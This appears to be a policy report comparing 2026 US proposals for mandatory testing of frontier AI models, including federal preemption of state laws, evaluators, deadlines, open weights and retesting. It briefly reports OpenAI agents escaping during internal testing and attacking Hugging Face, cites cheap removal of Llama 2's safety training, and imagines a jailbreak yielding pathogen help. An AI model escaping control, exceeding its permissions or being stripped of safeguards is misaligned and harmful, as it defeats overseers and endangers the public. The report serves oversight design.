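The American standard for the strength of car seats took effect in 1968 and has barely changed since. Regulators based it on an industry recommendation from 1963. After safety campaigners asked for a stronger rule in 1989, regulators reopened the question, but they dropped it in 2004. In 2021 Congress ordered them to look again, and in July 2024 they asked for comments on possible changes.

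Most carmakers now build seats far stronger than the old standard requires, so it didn't become a ceiling for them. But it is no longer much of a floor, since a carmaker can easily pass with weak seats and claim that they meet federal requirements.

An outdated standard can hold back better firms when it specifies the design. The seat standard was too weak, but it did not stop anyone from building a stronger seat. American headlight rules, however, required separate high and low beams, which ruled out headlights that dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle another driver. Toyota asked regulators in 2013 to allow these headlights, and the regulators agreed in February 2022, years after European drivers could buy them.

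A minimum conformance test for AI would usually resemble the seat standard, because it specifies a result and lets developers choose how to reach it. It could still accidentally penalise better designs, for example by passing only models that flatly refuse questions about self-harm.

Updating matters more for AI because the products change quickly. In an undated paper on California's law, ARI, an American advocacy group, notes that states such as California pass hundreds of bills a year and can fix an outdated law, while Congress can take years even when people agree on the change. ARI therefore wants any federal law to let an agency adjust which models are covered and what developers must report. It warns that Congress could otherwise lock in a standard that can't keep up. An agency with that power could still leave a standard alone for decades, as happened with car seats.

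### The dispute over state AI laws

In American law, preemption means that federal law overrides state law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In 2026, policy analysts warned that preemption could create a ceiling instead of a baseline, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

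In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft House bill that would suspend for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the bill appears to leave states free to regulate how people use or deploy AI.

The draft defines development to include deciding, before deployment, whether a model meets safety thresholds. A state therefore probably couldn't require a model to pass a test before release, but it might still be able to test a companion chatbot already on the market. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption clause made it harmful overall. No earlier preemption law had used the phrase "specifically regulating", and he doubted that courts would read it as covering only the few existing state laws on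 catastrophic risk.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), it would override state laws aimed at the most advanced models, such as the laws in California, New York and Illinois, but not those on child safety. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

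Senate negotiators were working on a separate bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would impose a duty of care on developers and override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether states would lose all their AI laws or only a few.

Anthropic's framework, published in June, says Congress should preempt state law only if it passes a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures. Even then, the framework would limit preemption to laws on the specific functions Congress had chosen to take over, such as testing for catastrophic risk, and would have courts resolve any ambiguity in the states' favour.

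In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The 37-page draft, last edited on 29 September, does not name the company, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). The bill would bar states from setting rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation, but would let them keep their laws on children, privacy, consumer protection and how companies use AI.

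Hashim reports that the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department, the federal agency in charge, could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could introduce a pass mark for catastrophic risks. The country could therefore have a ceiling on state rules without a federal floor for how safe a model must be.

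Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft's aim but accepted criticism of its wording. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". Cimino said the draft preserved liability under state common law, and that a revision would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that the company told lawmakers it would rewrite the clause.

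Preserving liability answers only part of the objection. A family could still sue for damages after a model hurt someone, but a state court might be unable to stop the model beforehand. That loss is serious for the hazards that worry people most, because damages can't undo an epidemic or restore control of an escaped model. Mowshowitz also argued that the draft fell well short of the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic had set as its condition for preemption.

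There is still a reasonable case for some preemption. Bullock points out that the federal government has far more money and expertise than any state, and that Illinois, which requires outside audits, has no explicit power to write detailed rules for them. He thinks replacing state laws on audits, disclosure and incident reporting with stronger federal versions would be a fair trade, as long as other state laws stayed in force. Cimino adds that some members of Congress won't support a law that leaves the states unrestricted.

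Whether that trade is worth making depends on what the states would otherwise do. Hashim expected stronger state laws soon, in which case a weak federal law would do more harm. A three-year limit, as in the June draft, reduces that harm but doesn't remove it, since the most capable models can change completely in that time.

### What the wording of the law can prevent

Legislators can largely prevent two of these problems by stating in the law that passing a test is evidence of care but not a defence, and that states may set stricter requirements. *Geier* shows that a general clause preserving liability may not be enough, so the law should also state that regulators don't intend the pass mark to limit what courts may expect.

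The law can only partly control whether a standard stays current. It can give an agency the power to revise the test and a deadline for doing so, and make the pass mark expire if the agency misses the deadline. But the agency still needs staff who can write a better standard, and an expired pass mark leaves no floor. It may therefore be safer to keep the old mark in force and let states set their own once the deadline has passed.

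Whether firms stop at the pass mark depends mostly on the market. Carmakers exceeded the legal minimum because buyers could see crash-test star ratings and wanted safer cars. Publishing AI test scores could give developers a similar reason to reduce faults that harm a chatbot's own users. For dangers to third parties, such as weapons, developers will have much less reason to exceed the pass mark unless they fear lawsuits or expect the regulator to raise the mark.

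## What mandatory testing has been proposed, and how do the designs differ?

In 2026, American companies, legislators and campaigners proposed at least six schemes for mandatory testing or assessment of the most advanced AI models. None has become law, and none sets a pass mark such as 285 refusals out of 300. Most would have experts judge whether a model's risks are acceptable. They differ on who the experts should be and whether an unfavourable judgement should stop a release.

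In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators were still pressing for a vote on AI legislation in September 2026.

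OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reprints the blueprint's clauses with a commentary. Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June. The most detailed text is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. By September three senators were negotiating another bill, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had listed six minimum conditions for any federal law in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in late November, sets out five principles that go further than Anthropic's June framework.

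### Which developers would the rules cover?

All six proposals aim at a few large companies. In September, OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) asked Congress for mandatory rules covering the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems, but not startups or small developers. OpenAI's blueprint leaves Congress to set the threshold.

Anthropic's proposed framework would apply to a company that develops models using more than $10^{25}$ operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

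The FRONTIER Act has three tiers, each with more duties than the one below:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. It must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer has also, over the past three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and pay for a yearly audit.
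- A very large frontier developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. An outside body must continually assess whether its precautions are good enough.

The two sets of thresholds can classify the same company differently. Suppose a company has trained a model using more than $10^{26}$ operations, spent $400 million in each of the last three years and earned $60 million in total. The FRONTIER Act would treat it as a large developer, but Anthropic's framework would leave it out because its yearly spending and revenue are both too low.

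Neither would cover the homework app from the start of this report, whose maker rents a model and leaves off the developer's filter. Both apply only to model developers, so a service that removes safeguards would not have to be tested unless another law required it.

### Which dangers, and who does the testing?

The proposals focus on catastrophic risks. Anthropic lists biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. OpenAI's list is similar but adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the possible harm, using the same thresholds for deaths and damage as California's law.

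This choice of hazards helps explain why nobody proposed a pass mark. The lists leave out the hazards for which a pass mark would be easiest to set, such as blunt requests for child abuse material. They all include loss of control, which has no agreed measurement. Khan makes a related criticism of OpenAI's blueprint, that its hardest measurement problems are central to it.

OpenAI wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once CAISI has enough staff. Under Anthropic's framework, developers would test their own models, and an independent evaluator with access to the models and unredacted reports would publish a review. To stop developers from seeking a lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases. The FRONTIER Act would let each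 very large developer choose among private verifiers that the Commerce Department has licensed.

ARI wants the government to do the checking at first, because no private market for it exists yet, and then gradually hand the work to approved private bodies. Amodei would accept government agencies or licensed third parties in that role and would also place evaluators inside each company, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. In mid-September, senators were still disputing who should do the testing. Stan reports that Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a separate framework in October that included a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal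 testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

Khan sees little reason to start with private assessors. Governments generally use them when there is too much work to do in-house, as with cloud computing services, but only about five laboratories develop the leading models. A government team could also use classified intelligence about weapons. It would have to recruit from the laboratories, though, and many recruits would expect to go back, so Khan recommends recusal rules and a waiting period before they return.

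### Who could stop a release?

Under OpenAI's blueprint, only the developer could block a model's release. CAISI would recommend changes, and the developer would publish the findings and its response, but it could then release the model without making those changes.

Anthropic's June framework offers legislators several options. An agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified, not independent, or given too little time or access, or if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. One option would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. Another would require it to sue and let a judge decide, as would the draft bill that Politico published in October.

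By November, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block releases and internal training that posed an unacceptable risk. The Senate draft would also let the government block a release, although negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a model | Time limits | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | CAISI, before public release | Only the developer | If CAISI misses a deadline, the developer may release | Not needed, as CAISI cannot block |
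| Anthropic, June | The developer, then an independent evaluator | An agency or a court, depending on the option chosen | A risk report at least every six months | Fast review by a court |
| FRONTIER Act, July | A licensed private verifier, for very large developers | The Commerce Secretary, if a catastrophic risk is imminent | Orders last 45 days, then 90 days at a time | A hearing, then federal court |
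| Senate draft, September | Undecided | The federal government | None published | Federal court |
| ARI | The government, later approved private bodies | The government, under defined rules | Left open | Left open |
| Amodei, November | Agencies or licensed third parties | The government, for internal use as well | A waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next | A "well-defined administrative process" |

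ARI comes closest to asking for a pass mark. It wants the government to set mandatory standards and says models must "pass" an evaluation before reaching the public. But to pass, the developer must have adequate safeguards against whatever dangerous abilities the testers find, and deciding what is adequate is still a judgement. In September ARI joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups in a letter asking Senate leaders for binding standards and independent audits (ARI, 2026). In October ARI released a further framework on making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026).

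### What does a judgement gain and lose?

The FRONTIER Act would leave much to a verifier's judgment. A developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, counting the probability and size of each. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits, with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the precautions are acceptable. If a second verifier puts the chance of disaster at 10%, the expected damage is $100 billion, and the same precautions are unacceptable.

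No test result can show whether 1% or 10% is right. The formula would also let a developer justify a large risk by promising large enough benefits, which companies that talk about curing most diseases could easily do. Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks in its licence application, so two verifiers could use different tests.

Expert judgement has advantages over a fixed list. An expert can respond to a danger that nobody anticipated, or notice that two modest abilities are dangerous together. A developer can't train a model on questions the expert hasn't asked yet. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report showed that the reason a model is safe may matter as much as the result.

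Decisions made without a pass mark are less predictable and less likely to treat companies equally. In June, the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which ARI describes as a de facto licensing scheme. A company in that position can't tell in advance what would satisfy officials. The proposals without a pass mark rely on procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. Anthropic wants equally capable models held to the same standard. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have to give written reasons and prove the case at a hearing, and no other official could use a different power to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophe.

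Procedural requirements protect a company better than they protect the public. A court can check whether the Secretary gave reasons and followed the steps, but nobody could use the Act's appeal process to challenge a decision not to act. With a pass mark, a failure would at least be visible, and someone would have to explain why the model was still on sale.

The two approaches can be combined without a new bill. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for assessments, and those requirements could include a few fixed tests for every verifier to run.

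### Deadlines and the evaluator's capacity

OpenAI's blueprint would require CAISI to finish each evaluation by a legal deadline. If CAISI ran out of time, staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that this would weaken the requirement most when CAISI had the most work.

If the deadline is six weeks and CAISI has two teams that each need six weeks per model, it can evaluate about 17 models a year. If five laboratories each submit four models a year, about three of the 20 will go on sale without a finished evaluation. A third team would raise capacity to 26, but laboratories tend to release models in response to each other's launches, and if all five submitted a model in the same week, two would still go unevaluated. A developer that expected its model to fail could also wait for a busy week to submit it.

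More money would help, but Khan thinks computing is the cheaper part. Secure computers for classified work and experts who could earn far more at a laboratory are harder to get. Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, over six times its current budget.

OpenAI has a fair reason for the deadline, since an agency that can delay a model indefinitely can block it without justifying the decision. American chemicals law has tried both defaults for when an agency misses its deadline. From 1976 a company could usually start making a new chemical if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had not acted within 90 days, which let through chemicals that nobody had properly examined. In 2016 Congress required companies to wait for the EPA's decision. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, later found that the EPA typically met the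 90-day limit in fewer than one case in ten. These delays also held up harmless chemicals.

Khan suggests a compromise in which a missed deadline brings a limited extension instead of automatic permission. Another compromise would be a short fixed test that CAISI could run on every model within days. If the longer evaluation overran, only models that had passed the short test could go on sale.

### Models that nobody can recall

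When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run it, and the developer can no longer see how people use it or add a filter. A duty to report incidents therefore hardly works for open models, as Khan points out. An order to withdraw an open model works little better. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them, and would cover modified versions and new models trained on the banned model's outputs. But it could not delete the copies on thousands of private computers.

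Testing before release matters more for open models, and the test has to be harder. Simon Lermen and colleagues (2023) removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A laboratory should therefore test what an open model can do after someone has removed its safeguards. Many useful open models would fail a strict version of that test.

Lehane warns against turning safety rules into a restriction on open models, most of which compete on cost and control and are not at the frontier. For now, thresholds based on training size would leave most of these models out. They would not help once an open model above the threshold had dangerous abilities. A regulator would then have to either keep its weights private or accept that their release could not be undone.

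### When is a retest due?

Developers change their services too often for a full evaluation each time. OpenAI asks for clear thresholds for re-evaluation but doesn't suggest any. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new feature, a new way for customers to retrain the model, or the release of its weights would be a substantial modification if it made a new risk assessment necessary. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write more precise criteria.

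Anthropic would require a new safety document when a model is materially more capable than any its developer has already released, or when a similar model has materially weaker safeguards. This rule could miss gradual gains. If a developer releases ten updates that each add 5% to a model's abilities, none may count as material compared with the one before, yet together they add 63%. Comparing each update with the last version that an outsider fully evaluated would close this gap. Anthropic's six-monthly risk reports would catch some of the growth, but a model could change a lot between reports.

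Another problem is that changes to filters can alter a service's refusal rate within a week. No expert panel could retest the service after every update, but a computer can resend 300 requests each time. The regulator could then call in experts when the score changed noticeably or the developer connected the model to a new tool.

### Models that never go on sale

A test before public release would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because they escaped while the company was still testing them. The main evaluation in OpenAI's blueprint has the same limit, although periodic outside assessments would cover powerful internal models. The FRONTIER Act goes further by having verifiers assess internal use and requiring large developers to send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from that use every three months. An emergency order could also stop internal use.

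Amodei's November principles would require a risk assessment when a company began training a new frontier model or started using one internally, and Stanton reports that the government could block either step. Before training there is no model to test, so officials could only judge the company's plans. Internal use is harder to define than a sale, because a laboratory may save hundreds of versions of a model during training and let a few engineers try some of them. A workable rule might apply once a model can run code unsupervised or reach the internet.

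The right tests are also different for a model used inside the company that developed it. Employees seldom ask it for a nerve agent recipe, so its refusal rate on such requests is a poor measure of the danger. Tests of whether the model cheats or exceeds its permissions are more relevant.

### What would it cost, and who would revise it?

The thresholds remove most of the burden from small companies. Suppose audits and paperwork cost $5 million a year. A developer that has spent $1 billion in three years, just above the FRONTIER Act's middle tier, would pay about 1.5% of its development budget. A company with a budget of $10 million could not afford the $5 million, but the Act would not require it to have an audit.

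Khan is more concerned that a growing company becomes subject to every requirement at once when it crosses the threshold. The FRONTIER Act makes this less abrupt with its tiers and gives a newly qualifying developer at least 90 days to comply.

The thresholds will also go out of date. The Commerce Department could raise the figures in the Act but not lower them. If better methods let someone train a dangerous model with $10^{25}$ operations, only Congress could bring it under the rules. Anthropic anticipates this problem in its framework and suggests that a threshold based on a model's abilities might replace the one based on computing.

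The FRONTIER Act relies partly on the verifiers for the tests themselves. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if new technology made the verifier's methods obsolete, and review its own rules for developers' safety frameworks every year. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the rulemaking power as narrow and subject to public comment. Khan thinks that process is worth the delay, because an agency that can freely rewrite its methods will hear most often from the companies that know most about them.

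### Could something else do the job better?

Cary Coglianese, a legal scholar who helped to define management-based rules, and Colton Crum argue in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025) that AI has too many uses and changes too fast for a regulator to specify safe results in advance. They prefer management-based rules to fixed limits, comparing such rules to a leash that lets a dog explore as long as its owner stays in control.

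There is evidence that requiring companies to write plans can work. Lori Bennear (2007) found that factories cut toxic releases more in American states that required pollution-prevention plans than in states that did not. But the advantage faded after about six years, and a regulator can seldom tell a sincere plan from a copied one. The FRONTIER Act's frameworks already follow this approach. A few fixed tests would show whether a company's plan had worked on the hazards they covered, without stopping the company from managing its other risks.

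Safety cases are more demanding because the developer has to argue that its system is safe, not only that it has a plan. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. They can still become mere paperwork. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved when it handed over the work. A pass/fail test would not have found the leaking fuel either, unless someone had thought to test for it. The accident is better evidence for giving reviewers time and independence than for replacing safety cases with a checklist.

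Liability would leave the precautions to the company, which usually knows its product best. Steven Shavell (1984) showed that this works badly when the harm could exceed everything the company owns, or when victims are unlikely to win a case. Both conditions are plausible for AI. A developer worth $20 billion has no more to lose from a $2 trillion disaster than from a $20 billion one. Gabriel Weil (2024) proposed that courts get around this by awarding punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. That would give developers a reason to prevent disasters, but it depends on such accidents injuring someone and reaching a court. Khan adds that a lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe.

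The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct. This protection would encourage new verifiers to enter the market, but a careless verifier would risk losing only its licence.

Graded public ratings are the mildest alternative. Los Angeles made restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, and Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) estimated that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%. Daniel Ho and colleagues (2019) rechecked the result with better data and found that a large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California just before the grades began, and that nearby counties without new grades showed the same fall. The benefit of grades is therefore uncertain even for a danger that diners care about. Ratings would probably do less to prevent harm from biological weapons,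 where the customer is rarely the victim.

### Is this regulatory capture?

Critics suspect the companies' motives. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry they are supposed to control. Sacks had made the same accusation in October 2025, when he said that Anthropic was spreading fear and that the resulting state laws were damaging startups. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of the November proposals outside Anthropic as chilly.

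The thresholds are a good answer to the charge about startups, because few startups spend $1 billion. The September letter to the Senate is another, because consumer groups with no models to sell asked for stricter government control than OpenAI did. A desire to shut out competitors therefore can't explain all the support. Amodei's plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own models. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of regulatory capture.

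Sacks's suspicion still has some basis. A limit on how fast AI may improve could protect whichever company is ahead when the limit takes effect. Khan identifies a less visible way the industry could benefit, through influence over how danger is measured. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its methods together with the laboratories and rely partly on figures they supply. Even a neutral law would favour the industry if companies had shaped the benchmarks that determine what counts as dangerous. Khan would let companies contribute expertise, but the public body would publish its methods, have outsiders check them and write the final version itself.

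In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a patchwork of state rules is expensive and confusing, and that a federal law is worth having only if it replaces them. Because this objection is to having many tests, a single federal test would reduce the cost, though companies would save less if states could still add their own.

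### One release under two designs

Suppose a very large developer plans to release a model on 1 March. On 20 February, an evaluator finds that an easy jailbreak makes the model give detailed help, unavailable elsewhere, with a deadly pathogen.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, the evaluator works for CAISI, which recommends a stronger filter. The developer can either add the filter or publish the finding, explain why it disagrees, and release the model on 1 March as planned. If CAISI had been too busy to run the biology tests before its deadline, the developer could still release the model that day, and the public would not hear about the jailbreak.

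Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator works for the developer's licensed verifier. If the verifier decides the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, by 23 February. On 25 February the Secretary can serve a provisional order that blocks the release. The developer has until 7 March to request a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses by 11 April unless the Secretary issues a final one, which lasts 90 days and is renewable. If the developer fixes the filter and the danger passes, the Secretary must lift the order. A developer that releases the model despite the order faces a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and managers who deliberately defy it risk prison.

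The verifier might consider the risk unacceptable but not imminent, perhaps because a terrorist would still need a year of laboratory work. It would then recommend a stronger filter, and the developer would have 14 days to reply in writing. The Act doesn't expressly let anyone stop the release, so the model would go on sale on 1 March under both designs. The developer would have to publish the verifier's findings, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving them, so customers might use the model for weeks before they learned of the weakness.
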